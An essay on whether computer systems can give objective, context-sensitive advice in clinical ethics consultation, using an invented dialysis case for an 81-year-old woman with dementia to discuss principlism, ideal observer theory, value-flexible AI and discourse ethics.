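# Objectivity and context in machine ethics for clinical decisions

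## Clinical ethics, and machines built to advise on it

Clinical ethics is the part of medical ethics that deals with decisions about individual patients, such as whether to start or stop life-sustaining treatment, whether to accept a refusal, and who should choose for a patient who cannot. Many hospitals offer clinical ethics consultation, in which an ethicist or a committee advises on morally difficult cases. Since the mid-2000s, a few research groups have tried to build computer programs that give the same sort of advice. They hope to make the advice easier to get and less dependent on who gives it. A persistent doubt is that these decisions depend on details of a patient's life and situation that a program will miss.

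### What a consultation is

Faihs (2025), in *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, traces the practice to the United States of the 1970s, when organ transplants and intensive care gave doctors choices that earlier generations had not faced. Since 1992 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required them to have some mechanism for handling ethical questions, and 81% of US hospitals had a consultation service by 2007.

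*Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed*, which the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities circulated as a draft for review, describes in detail what consultants do. A consultation starts with a request from a patient, relative, nurse, doctor or administrator about a particular patient whose care is under way. The consultant reads the medical record and any relevant policies, then talks to the people involved to establish the facts and what each of them cares about. The consultant then explains the ethical ideas that bear on the case and sets out the acceptable options, with a reason for each.

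Doctors request most clinical ethics consultations. *Is there a need for a clear advice?* covers 243 consultations at one university hospital between 2008 and 2019. Doctors requested 81.1% of them, relatives 9.5% and nurses 4.9%, and a patient requested one.

Ethics consultants give advice, and it is often modest. In the ASBH draft, the most common recommendations concern the process, such as trying to reach the patient's daughter, assessing whether the patient can make the decision, or holding another family meeting in a week. Consultants should speak against an unethical plan and say so when only one option is defensible. When several are acceptable, according to the draft, they should be careful about recommending just one, because that choice should rest on the patient's values and the clinicians' medical judgement. A program that answers every case with "treat" or "do not treat" would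 therefore sometimes give a recommendation that a good human consultant would deliberately withhold.

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants ethics consultants to be "advisors and educators rather than decision makers". Under the AMA's *10.7.1 Ethics Consultations* (2022), nobody has to accept a recommendation, though a doctor who departs from one should explain why. In separate guidance on ethics committees, the AMA (2022) expects each committee to have at least one member from the community and to document its recommendations in the patient's medical record. If the parties still disagree, the question often becomes who has the authority to choose, with the courts as the last resort. A well-informed patient who is able to decide may refuse any treatment, even against the wishes of family and staff, but cannot demand one that clinicians consider medically inappropriate.

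### An invented case

This invented case will serve as an example throughout. An 81-year-old woman has moderate dementia, and her kidneys are failing. Dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, usually three times a week, would probably lengthen her life. Her daughter wants her to have it. Years ago, before the dementia, the patient remarked that she did not want "machines". Nobody asked at the time what she meant, and she left no written instructions. Her kidney doctor is unsure what to do and requests an ethics consultation.

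*Clinical ethics case consultation in a university department of cardiology* describes 24 ethics consultations at a German hospital. The patients were 79 years old on average, and 20 of the 24 could not make the decision themselves. In 18 cases, the main reason for the request was uncertainty about whether the benefits of a medically indicated treatment outweighed its harms.

### The four principles

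Consultants most often discuss such a case in terms taken from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, two American ethicists who first published their *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. Their framework, principlism, has four principles, which Gillon (1994) summarised for doctors in *Medical ethics*. Respect for autonomy is the obligation to let people run their own lives by their own deliberation, so far as this is compatible with equal respect for everyone else affected. Informed consent and confidentiality follow from it. Beneficence is the obligation to help, and non-maleficence is the obligation not to harm. Doctors have to consider these two together because nearly every attempt to help carries some risk of harm. Justice is the obligation to decide fairly between competing claims, for instance when there are more patients than dialysis places.

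The principles depend on one another more than they appear to in the list. Gillon gives the example of mastectomy, which is a clear net benefit for one woman with breast cancer, while for another the damage to her sense of herself as a woman may outweigh even a longer life. So a doctor cannot work out what beneficence requires without asking the patient, and in the invented case the patient may be unable to answer.

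Each of the four principles is *prima facie*, which means it binds unless another principle outweighs it in the case at hand. Gillon credits the term to the philosopher W. D. Ross. For the 81-year-old, beneficence is a reason to offer dialysis, because it may give her more time. Non-maleficence is a reason against it, because the sessions may exhaust and frighten her. Autonomy is another reason against it if the old remark reflects a settled wish. The framework lays out these reasons but does not rank them. Gillon acknowledged this in 1994, remarking that it disappoints people who expect to feed the facts into "an algorithm or computer" and receive the answer, and acknowledged it again in a 2015 defence of the principles.

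In a 2022 talk on the website of the Society of Apothecaries (2023), he added an argument he takes from Kant that there can be no rule for judging between conflicting principles, because it would need a second rule to say when it applies, the second would need a third, and so on in an infinite regress. This is a good argument against hoping to write down in full how to weigh principles. It is weaker against the idea that weighing them can be learned from examples, which is roughly how doctors learn to do it, and people who build learning systems are relying on that possibility.

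### When the patient cannot decide

A patient has decisional capacity when she can make a particular treatment choice for herself. *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988) divides capacity into four abilities: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating one's own situation and its consequences, and reasoning with the information. Moderate dementia can damage some of these and spare others. The woman in the invented case might clearly refuse dialysis without grasping that she may die sooner as a result. Capacity therefore comes in degrees, but clinicians usually have to give a yes-or-no verdict, as Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*.

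The same paper describes a standard order of places to look for the patient's wishes if the verdict is no. The first is the advance directive, a document in which a person states beforehand what treatment she would accept. In most jurisdictions it is valid if she signed it as an adult with full capacity, has not revoked it and asked for nothing unlawful. Such documents are often vague or don't fit the situation that arises. The second is a surrogate, usually the next of kin or someone a court has named, who tries to make the choice the patient would have made. This is called substituted judgement. When nobody knows what the patient would have wanted, the decision is based on her best interests, which Meier and colleagues define as the option with the best expected clinical outcome by standards most people share.

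In the invented case, the mother's remark about machines is not an advance directive, because it was spoken and was not about kidneys. The daughter is the likely surrogate, but so far she has expressed only her own wish for dialysis, and a consultant would want to know whether she thinks her mother shared it. If she cannot say, the decision rests on the clinical outcome under Meier and colleagues' definition of best interests. English practice gives more consideration to the remark. *Quality statement 4* from NICE, which issues guidance to the health service in England, ties best-interests decisions to the Mental Capacity Act 2005 and has staff find out, wherever possible, about the person's past and present wishes, feelings, values and beliefs. Two careful programmers could therefore each build "best interests" into a system and get different answers for the same woman.

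### Machines that advise

Machine ethics is the attempt to build computer systems that make moral judgements or advise on them. *Machine Medical Ethics* (van Rysewyk and Pontier, 2015), a collection of essays on the medical branch of the field, lists questions that were open then and largely remain so: which ethical theory should govern a medical machine, whether it needs a theory at all, and when it should share praise or blame with people. One contributor, Tatjana Kochetkova, proposes confining machines to "consensus cases", those for which professional codes already exist. This is prudent, but it would exclude much of what people bring to an ethics consultation, including the dialysis case.

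A system that makes decisions has its output take effect unless somebody steps in, while one that advises gives a person a recommendation they are free to ignore. The AMA gives human ethics consultants the same advisory role, and Meier and colleagues intend their program, METHAD, only for supervised use. In practice, though, advice can have much the same effect as a decision if people defer to it. A 1997 report that the AMA keeps alongside its current opinion repeats a warning that ethics "experts" may receive undue deference, and a tired doctor may defer just as readily to a number on a screen.

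Systems also differ in where their answers come from. In the oldest design, a programmer writes the rules by hand, such as "if the patient is an adult with full capacity, follow her preference." Anyone can read such a rule and object to it. Meier and colleagues argue that rules of this kind are difficult to use in medical ethics because they treat things as either true or false, while ethical discussion needs something more graded. They add that the factors interact in so many ways that the list of rules soon becomes long and convoluted. Handwritten rules also don't cover considerations the programmer never thought of, such as half-remembered remarks about machines.

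The alternative is for an algorithm to learn from past cases. Each case comes with a training label, the answer the algorithm should treat as correct, and the algorithm adjusts itself until its outputs come close to the labels. The developers keep some labelled cases back as a test set and try the finished system on them, because an algorithm can score well on familiar cases and still do badly on new ones. Two systems built for clinical ethics, MedEthEx (2006) and METHAD (2022), use this approach.

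In medicine generally, labels can be fairly reliable, as when a pathologist marks an image of tissue as tumour or healthy. Meier and colleagues admit that ethical situations rarely have an "objectively correct" solution, so the label for an ethical case records what a committee or ethicist recommended. A high score on the test set therefore shows that the system agrees with the people who supplied the labels, but not whether those people were right.

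Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a third kind. Developers train them to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then adjust them further, partly using people's ratings of their answers. Nobody has to decide beforehand which features of a case matter. A doctor can type in the whole story, including the remark, and get several paragraphs of advice. But the model has no short list of rules or weights to inspect, and the reasons given in the advice may not be what produced the recommendation.

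### Why anyone wants to try

The most obvious motive for building such machines is that ethics consultation is scarce. A benchmarking exercise in Health Care Ethics USA found that American hospitals with 6 to 24 beds reported less than one consultation a year on average, against almost 160 at hospitals with more than 500 beds. Small hospitals' lower patient numbers explain only part of this difference. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (2021) found that size, location and academic affiliation affected the number of consultations through their effect on ethics staffing. Even where a service exists, many clinicians never use it. *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* surveyed staff at one US academic medical centre, where 92% of the responding physicians had met an ethical dilemma and 51% had ever requested a consultation. Only one physician in ten replied, so these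 figures are rough.

Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, reviewed 44 publications for academics' reasons for and against this use of AI. Some authors want a tool on every hospital computer, so that small hospitals and primary care have support with ethical decisions. Others hope to ease the burden on surrogates of choosing for someone else. The reviewers point to the moral distress of doctors and nurses who feel unable to handle such decisions, which can lead to burnout or resignation. They searched the literature in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Of the five tools in their sample, only METHAD existed, as a proof of concept, so most of these reasons are predictions about machines that had not yet been built.

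Another motive for building these machines is to provide advice faster. In the German cardiology department, patients had typically been in hospital for 12.5 days before anyone requested a consultation, and a committee is of little use to a team that must act within the hour. Meier and colleagues imagine using advisory algorithms in emergencies that require more moral decisions than people could make in the time available.

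Another complaint is that human advice is biased and inconsistent. The AMA's 1997 report considers consultation most open to charges of bias when it has to resolve a dispute. It also describes services that range from a whole committee to a single consultant, with training in anything from philosophy to law, so the same patient might well get different advice in different hospitals. According to work that Benzinger and colleagues cite, surrogates often cannot separate their own preferences from the patient's. Some authors in the review expect an algorithm to do better. On questions of justice, though, most of the reasons that the reviewers found counted against using one. A system may absorb the biases in its training data, and a hospital or insurer could tune it to favour its own budget.

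These motives call for different standards. A hospital with less than one consultation a year might benefit from a merely decent tool, since the alternative is often no advice at all. Those who appeal to human bias and inconsistency are claiming more. Their claim raises the questions of whether a machine could be more objective than the doctor, the daughter and the committee who now decide, and whether it could respond to the particulars of this patient, including a remark whose meaning nobody is sure of. A machine could do the first without the second. For example, a program that recommended dialysis for every 81-year-old with failing kidneys would be consistent, but it would ignore everything this woman had said about dialysis.

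## Five meanings of objectivity, and which a machine could have

Someone who asks for a more objective answer about the 81-year-old's dialysis could mean several things. Her doctor may want the answer that is right regardless of what anyone thinks, while the hospital may only want two patients in the same condition to get the same advice. People arguing about moral machines often switch from one meaning to another, and offer evidence that a machine is consistent to support a claim that its answers are true.

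### What people mean by "objective"

In the most ambitious sense, an objective judgement is true independently of anyone's opinion. A patient's potassium level doesn't depend on what the ward staff believe, and moral realists think there are moral facts of this kind too. Doctors can check a diagnosis with a biopsy or by waiting to see how the disease develops, but they have no comparable way to check a judgement that a patient should start dialysis. If the patient starts it and lives another difficult year, everyone can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether starting was right. If moral questions have true answers, an algorithm could give them, even by chance, but nobody could confirm that they were true by comparing them with the facts.

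Impartiality means that nobody's interests count for more merely because of who they are. It is easier to test, because an investigator can change a detail that should make no difference, such as the patient's religion, and see whether the answer changes. The test suits algorithms well, since an investigator can run the same case thousands of times with a single word altered, whereas a doctor would soon notice the repetition. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* adds that machines have no personal desires or self-interest and so can apply a rule evenly.

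That paper's point is sound but incomplete, because a program with no interests of its own may still serve those of the insurer that paid for it. The test also depends on a list of details that should make no difference, and people disagree about what belongs on it, such as a patient's age.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, define consistency for a machine as returning the same output when given the same moral criteria, the same relevant facts and the same kind of request. Handwritten rules meet this definition automatically, but large language models may not. Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, point out that such a model can give different judgements, with different reasons, when presented with the same dilemma twice.

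We can also call a verdict objective when competent judges, working separately, all reach it. Ben-Moshe notes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that it would be circular to define good conditions for judging as those that produce the right results. Competence therefore has to mean something else, such as knowing the facts and having no stake in the outcome. An algorithm can do well by this standard of agreement, because training it on experts' answers makes its output resemble theirs.

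Lastly, a judgement can be objective because it comes from a procedure that people can inspect and challenge. Courts, for example, publish their reasons and let the losing side appeal. An ethics recommendation would qualify if the daughter could learn what counted in its favour, object, and have somebody reconsider it. Handwritten rules are easier to inspect than a language model. But a challenge is only worth making if someone has the authority to change the outcome, so software can be at most one part of such a procedure.

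Something can be objective in one of these senses but not in another. A program whose only rule is "always treat" is consistent and treats rich and poor alike, and anyone can read the rule and object to it. But it is often wrong, since a patient with full capacity may refuse dialysis. Agreement doesn't guarantee truth either. A group of slaveholders who had studied every relevant fact might still have agreed with one another that slavery was acceptable. An infallible oracle that never gave reasons would be objective in the sense of truth but not in the sense of procedure.

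### The ideal observer

The philosophical case for machine objectivity draws on ideal observer theory, which Roderick Firth set out in 1952. According to Firth, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Giubilini and Savulescu list the observer's six traits. It is omniscient about non-ethical facts, "omnipercipient" (able to imagine and use all those facts at once), disinterested, dispassionate, consistent, and otherwise a normal human being. The facts it knows must be non-ethical because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew what was right.

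In Firth's version, the observer's approval is what makes the act right. In a weaker version, the approval is only evidence that the act is right. Both versions connect truth to knowledge, impartiality and consistency, and computers seem to have a good chance of acquiring some of these. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, quotes the philosopher Richard Brandt, who thought one merit of the theory was that it explains why people facing a moral decision value advice from knowledgeable, impartial and consistent people.

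Critics often object that nobody can know what an ideal observer would think. Firth said that any plausible description of it would be a partial description of God, and Ben-Moshe argues that we have no clear reason to be bound by the decisions of an observer so remote from human sensibilities. Kawall replies that we only have to predict the observer's reactions. We can predict how a bat will behave without having echolocation, and we can be confident that an ideal observer would disapprove of torture. Firth was explaining what moral claims mean, not recommending that people imagine themselves as the observer when they make decisions.

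This is a good reply for easy cases, but in the dialysis case the verdict may depend on what it is like for a confused woman to sit attached to a machine three times a week. Firth's observer can imagine that vividly. A computer with access to every medical journal has a great deal of information about dialysis, but that doesn't settle whether it can imagine the woman's experience.

### An advisor that works from the user's values

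Giubilini and Savulescu propose software that would come closer to the ideal observer than people do. Their artificial moral advisor takes moral criteria from its user, gathers the facts those criteria make relevant, and ranks the available options by how well they meet the criteria. Most of their examples are everyday choices, such as finding a restaurant that serves no meat from intensive farms for someone who cares about animal welfare. A user without a worked-out moral theory would answer questions about what she finds appropriate in various circumstances, and the software would derive rules from her answers and reuse them.

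The advisor would be dispassionate and consistent, and also disinterested unless the user instructed it to favour someone. Unlike Firth's observer, who knows every non-ethical fact, a real program has to pick out the relevant ones, and in this design the user's values determine what it looks for. All its advice therefore has the conditional form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", and can be consistent and impartial without any claim to truth.

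In a hospital, it is not obvious who the user is. If the doctor and the patient's daughter each enter their own values, the advisor may correctly derive opposite recommendations about dialysis. It should presumably use the patient's values, but nobody is sure what those are.

The design has another problem in medicine. Giubilini and Savulescu would have moral experts install "moral filters", such as a ban on advising anyone to kill or steal, so that the advisor does not help a psychopath as readily as a saint. They accept that killing is sometimes permissible and that the advisor would be unreliable in those cases, but they expect them to be very rare. That expectation is reasonable for advice about restaurants, but in clinical ethics the question of whether withdrawing life support counts as killing comes up all the time, and people disagree about the answer. The experts would have to build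 one answer into the filter, and their opinion would then shape advice that users believed to follow from their own values.

Giubilini and Savulescu are not relativists. They regard the user-relative advisor as a practical first step, and they hope that surprising advice would prompt users to reconsider their principles. It might, but as they admit, the user would assess the advice by the same criteria she had entered.

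### Modelling people at their best

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) makes a more detailed proposal. A kidney transplant surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg that he was woken at 3 a.m. because a donor had died, and had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want an AI that could show him what he would decide in better conditions. They take the idea from Justice Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

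Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Ignorance, confusion and bias are faults in a moral judgement by the standards of the very people who make it.
2. Surveys can establish which features of a case people think should and should not count.
3. An algorithm trained on people's choices between patients can learn to predict what each person would choose.
4. Researchers can correct those predictions to show what the person would choose if informed, clear-headed and unbiased.
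5. The corrected predictions are evidence of what is right.

The opening premise is hard to deny, since even people who doubt that there are moral truths criticise opponents for being ignorant or prejudiced. The premise is weaker for "excessive emotion", which the authors also count as a source of error. The daughter's distress about losing her mother could be distorting her judgement, or it could be helping her notice something the kidney doctor has missed.

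Researchers would survey the public, doctors and hospital administrators about what should decide who gets a kidney. They would then tidy the answers, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the edited list with new participants. In preliminary results, the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not count, and almost all agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success should. Most wanted smoking and alcohol abuse to count, but participants were divided over criminal records and dependants. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg are clear that a survey shows only what people think is relevant, so this step establishes a kind of agreement, and a different sample might agree on something else. The method also suits allocation better than consultation, because every candidate for a kidney has an age and a place on the waiting list,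 while a consultation may depend on details few patients share, such as an ambiguous remark about machines.

The prediction step is the easiest to check. Participants choose between two patients whose features conflict, or flip a coin if they see no significant difference, and the algorithm has to predict choices it has not seen. Because the algorithm uses categories that people supplied, researchers can inspect the model and see which features drove a person's decisions. However, they can ask about only a fraction of the possible combinations. Nine features, each favouring one patient or the other, produce 512 combinations before anyone varies the size of the differences. People also answer the same question differently on different days or when the wording changes, so there may be no single pattern of choices to predict.

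The correction step matters most, but it is also the weakest. Bias is the easiest part to correct. Researchers can withhold a patient's race, then check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of a kidney, in case something like a postcode is acting as a proxy for race. This check requires data on race, so the system as a whole cannot be blind to it. To correct for ignorance, researchers can give participants more information and see whether their choices change, although someone has to decide which information is worth giving.

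Confusion is much harder to deal with. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest describing patients by three, six or nine features. If a participant gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the extra detail may have confused her. But they concede that confusion might be hard to distinguish from context-dependence, and one of their examples shows how serious this problem is. Many people think that having several children is a reason to give a parent the kidney, but that it counts for less, or not at all, if the parent has been convicted of child abuse. Here an added fact rightly changes the weight of another. A program that treated the change as confusion would replace a good judgement with a worse one. To avoid this, its designers would already need to know which combinations of facts matter morally, which is much of what the method was supposed to find out.

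The paper concludes only that an ideal observer's judgements would be evidence of what is right. It acknowledges that not all its proposed corrections have been tested, and it leaves the decision with the doctor. If the model's output matches the surgeon's judgement at 3 a.m., he can be more confident; if it doesn't, he should stop and think, or call someone. This use seems defensible even if the correction for confusion never works, because a model of the surgeon's own rested judgements would still be less erratic than he is at that hour. It would make him more consistent by his own standards, and perhaps more impartial. Whether it would bring him closer to the truth depends on how good his rested judgements are.

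### When informed people still disagree

Suppose the method worked perfectly for both the doctor and the daughter, and their corrected models still gave different answers about dialysis. Sceptics about moral truth argue that when people who know the facts and have no bias still disagree, the best explanation is that there is no fact of the matter to discover. If the sceptics are right, a machine cannot discover one either.

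Realists can fairly reply that persistent disagreement shows that somebody is mistaken or that the question is hard, and people disagree about hard questions in every field. Kawall makes the related point that any plausible theory of morality will include complex cases in which people cannot be certain they have the right answer. People who disagree in real hospitals are also far from ideal judges. They are tired, they know different things, and some of them are about to lose a parent, so their disagreements are weak evidence about what ideal judges would think.

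The anti-realists Ben-Moshe addresses can still call a biased or ignorant judgement mistaken, because they hold that the responses of people in suitable conditions constitute the moral standard. Such views face a puzzle about how people can disagree morally. If "dialysis would be wrong" meant only "I disapprove of dialysis", the doctor and the daughter would not be contradicting each other. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on this point. On that theory, moral claims are about how any ideal observer would react, not about the speaker's own feelings, so the doctor and the daughter are making incompatible claims about the same thing.

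But ideal observers might disagree. Value pluralists would expect this, because they think that several values are irreducible and that reasonable people may rank them differently. Ben-Moshe cites Thomas Carson's view that if all ideal observers would agree on only some moral issues, the truth lies somewhere between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism. Killing a patient for her money would then be objectively wrong, while the question of dialysis for this 81-year-old might have no uniquely right answer.

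Realists and this sort of anti-realist therefore disagree about what a machine could achieve in principle. A realist can hope for a machine that is right when every committee is wrong, though nobody would be able to tell. This sort of anti-realist thinks a machine could at most work out what suitable judges would conclude. They have less to disagree about when designing an actual system, and both have reason to want it to report when good judges are split. The realist will worry that the minority is correct, and the anti-realist will worry that a single confident recommendation would suggest a fact where there is none.

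### Labels nobody can certify

The training labels for ethical cases, including METHAD's, record human judgements that no one can certify as true. If those judgements share a mistake, the algorithm will learn it and score well for repeating it.

One reply is that people are in the same position. Junior doctors learn from seniors what to do when a patient refuses treatment, and nobody certified the seniors' answers either. Most philosophers also no longer think that knowledge requires certainty. This reply is right, so uncertified labels are a reason to trust a machine no more than its teachers, but not a reason to trust it less. Collecting labels from many judges helps with errors that differ between judges, but not with errors they all make.

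Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have a cleverer way around the problem. Their labels record which patient a particular person chose, which is a plain fact. But the algorithm therefore predicts only what someone would judge, which leaves open whether the judgement is right.

The same difficulty arises when developers want to know whether a finished system gives good advice. Kim and Ahn built an artificial moral advisor from several language models that propose principles, raise counterarguments and weigh the considerations on each side. They compared four versions of it over 500 runs each. Scores for justifying the advice and for fitting accepted norms were higher when the reasoning was spread over several models. But the system's own language models did the scoring, with no human ethicists involved, and Kim and Ahn say the results do not establish whether the advice is morally valid. Human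 ethicists would have been a better check, though they too could only have reported whether they agreed with the advice.

### Values hidden in the design

A system can be consistent, impartial and well supported by evidence and still contain a moral choice that nobody notices. In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) makes this case against Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that specialists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained to recommend cancer treatments. It read the patient's record, searched the medical literature and sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by statistics on disease-free survival, which McDougall takes to mean that the ranking rested on one value, maximising lifespan.

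Many patients share that value, but not all do. One person with terminal cancer wants every available month, while another would give up some time to avoid more chemotherapy. Both got the same ranking, and nothing on the screen showed that it reflected a preference. McDougall worries about a return to paternalism, with "computer knows best" in place of "doctor knows best".

McDougall argues that a patient's values should determine how treatments are ranked, and not be a reaction to a list that already exists. She therefore rejects the reply that Watson only advised, and that the doctor and patient could bring in the patient's values as they went through the list together. How much this timing matters in practice is an empirical question, and Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest a way to study it. Researchers who evaluate decision aids for patients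 already measure value-congruence, the fit between what patients choose and what they care about. They could measure the same thing in patients whose doctors use a system like Watson. If patients who care most about comfort kept ending up with the treatment at the top of a survival ranking, that would support McDougall's view.

Her remedy is "value-flexible" AI, which would base the ranking on each patient's values. This resembles the artificial moral advisor, but here the values should clearly be the patient's. It also makes the moral choice visible, but the designers still influence the ranking because they decide which values a patient can enter and how the system trades them off.

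Values also change. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports the criticism that such advisors assume stable principles, whereas people's moral values keep shifting with experience and circumstance. McDougall leaves open whether a system could adapt as a patient's priorities change over an illness. The woman with dementia may not even be able to tell the system what she values now, and the only evidence of what she valued earlier is one sentence.

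### Objectivity as a procedure

If nobody can certify the answers, one option is to judge the process that leads to them. Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation*, applies this idea to clinical decision support, software that helps clinicians choose tests and treatments. Lozano draws on discourse ethics, a theory that the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas developed and the Spanish philosopher Adela Cortina extended to institutions. Its central claim is that a moral norm is valid only if the people it affects could approve it in a discussion. Habermas requires that everyone affected have an equal chance to take part, that anyone be free to question any claim or express any need, and that no one be under pressure to keep quiet. He also requires that all concerned could accept, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences of everybody following the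 norm.

Habermas thinks these conditions are more than a matter of taste, because someone who argues seriously is trying to convince others with reasons, and so already treats them as entitled to ask for reasons and to reply. Someone who argues that some of those affected have no right to reply is therefore contradicting what they already accept by arguing.

Applied to software, the theory favours systems that help people deliberate rather than systems that steer them to an answer. Lozano takes this distinction from a review by Franziska Poszler and Benjamin Lange, who found that steering tends to discourage users from thinking a moral problem through. In the dialysis case, a deliberative system might set out the likely course of treatment, ask what the patient said about machines and in what context, and point out that the daughter has so far given only her own view. Lozano also wants the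 people affected to have a say during development, and users to be able to trace each recommendation to its reasons and contest it. The training labels could also come from discussion. In a scheme Lozano adapts from other researchers, experts score a range of cases independently, then meet to argue about them before anyone trains a system on the results.

The great advantage of this standard is that one can check whether a system meets it without first knowing the right answer. For example, one can find out whether the daughter received reasons and whether her objection made any difference. Dialogue also helps to find bias. Kawall quotes the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, who argues that people cannot reliably detect their own prejudices by thinking alone, while others may see them at once. Kawall replies that a believer in ideal observers can agree, and use dialogue to work out what the observer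 would think. On that view, an open procedure is also some evidence of truth, although a group can follow every rule of fair discussion and still reach a bad decision.

Lozano's proposal is conceptual and reports no built or tested system, and some of its promises go beyond what the theory supports. Lozano expects software to mirror human moral reasoning yet exclude favouritism and emotional reasoning, but doesn't explain how designers would separate the two. Lozano also gives people trained in moral philosophy a special role, which is hard to reconcile with the proposal's rejection of experts who decide for others.

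The conditions for fair discussion are hardest to meet in the cases that most often reach an ethics consultant. Apel acknowledged that ideal conditions rarely exist, and a hospital ward at night is far from ideal. More importantly, the patient often lacks capacity, as most patients in the German cardiology consultations did, so someone else has to speak for the patient. In the invented case, that would probably be the daughter, who would be speaking both for her mother and for herself.

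## Why the same fact can count differently from one patient to the next

Dialysis can be right for one patient and wrong for another, even when both have the same failing kidneys and the same odds of living another year on it. The usual explanation, that such decisions depend on context, is true but covers four separate problems. A program that handles one of them may fail badly at another.

### Four problems of context

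Often the problem is missing facts. Nobody knows what the 81-year-old woman meant by "machines". She may have been thinking of a brother who spent his last weeks on a ventilator, or of any treatment with tubes. Nobody has checked whether she could sit through a four-hour dialysis session, or whether the unit would agree to a trial period. A good adviser would ask about these things before recommending anything.

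The moral weight of one fact may depend on another, even when all the facts are known. For most patients, the fact that dialysis would probably lengthen their life is a reason to start it, but it may be a reason not to if the patient finds every additional month a burden. Collecting more data doesn't help if the program always counts a longer life in favour of treatment.

Someone also has to decide which facts are relevant. The woman's medical record may run to hundreds of pages and include potassium levels, a hip operation, a change of address and a nurse's note that she pulls out her drip at night. The note matters a great deal, because a patient who pulls at the lines during dialysis can bleed. The change of address probably doesn't matter unless her new home is, say, an hour's drive from the dialysis unit. A checklist lists the relevant facts in advance, so it works best for the sort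 of patient it was designed for.

Some facts emerge only in conversation. If a nurse asks the woman about machines, the woman may not remember the remark but may say she wants to be at home when her sister visits. While explaining her mother's views, the daughter may notice that she has been describing her own fears. No program could have looked these facts up, because nobody had put them into words before.

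### When a longer life counts against treatment

Simple arithmetic shows what it takes for one fact to reverse another. Suppose a program gives each option a score and recommends the highest. Let L be 1 if the treatment prolongs life and 0 if it doesn't. Let W be 1 if the patient finds prolongation a burden and 0 if she doesn't. The simplest score is a weighted sum:

score = aL + bW

If the designers set a at 0.6 and b at −1.0, dialysis scores 0.6 for a patient who welcomes more time and −0.4 for one who finds it a burden, so the program seems to take each patient's attitude into account.

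The problem appears when the program compares dialysis with care that keeps her comfortable without prolonging her life. W describes the patient, so it has the same value under both options. Dialysis scores a + b and comfort care scores b, so the difference is a. Dialysis therefore scores 0.6 higher for both patients, however negative b is.

A reversal needs a term for the two facts occurring together:

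score = aL + bW + cLW

The product LW is 1 only if the treatment prolongs life and the patient finds that a burden. For such a patient, L adds a + c instead of a, and it counts against treatment when that sum is negative. With c at −1.0, the sum is −0.4, and the result favors comfort care.

| Score | Patient | Dialysis | Comfort care | Dialysis minus comfort care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aL + bW | welcomes more time | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
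| aL + bW | finds it a burden | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| aL + bW + cLW | welcomes more time | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| aL + bW + cLW | finds it a burden | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

If c is −0.3, a longer life still counts in favour of dialysis but only half as much, and if c is −0.6, it makes no difference.

A designer might avoid the product by replacing L with a better feature, such as "gives the patient time she wants", which could safely count in favour every time. But a person would then have to do the difficult part, working out whether she wants the time, before entering the case.

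The other option is to let the program estimate the products from past cases, but there are many products to estimate. Twenty yes-or-no facts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The 243 ethics consultations from the university hospital mentioned earlier only slightly outnumber the pairs.

### Specifying and balancing principles

Doctors and ethicists handle these dependencies without multiplying numbers. Philosophers disagree about how they do it, and each account suggests a different kind of machine.

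Beauchamp and Childress, who devised the four principles, think people with good judgment balance the principles when they conflict. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, a paper about doctors who use machine-learning advice, objects that "weight" and "balance" are metaphors that don't tell anyone how to reason. Saying that balancing takes practical wisdom names the skill without explaining it. The paper quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who says there is no metric for trading one kind of norm against another. She also points out that doctors usually have to satisfy several principles at once. For example, a surgeon can't make up for poor care by obtaining consent well.

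Beauchamp and Childress can reply that they do restrict balancing. Whoever overrides a principle must have better reasons for overriding it than for following it, must lack a morally preferable alternative, and must infringe the principle as little as possible. These conditions help somewhat with the 81-year-old. If the doctor is inclined to override the old remark, a four-week trial of dialysis with an agreed stopping point infringes her autonomy less than open-ended treatment would. The conditions narrow the options, but they don't settle whether overriding the remark is justified.

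In 1990, the American philosopher Henry Richardson proposed that judges should often specify principles instead of weighing them, adding detail about when, how and to whom a principle applies until the conflict goes away. "Respect autonomy" might become "follow a spoken refusal from the past if the patient had thought about it, if it covered treatment like this, and if nothing she does now contradicts it", which a programmer could work with. But people might choose the details that give the answer they already wanted. The daughter, for example, could add "unless the remark was vague".

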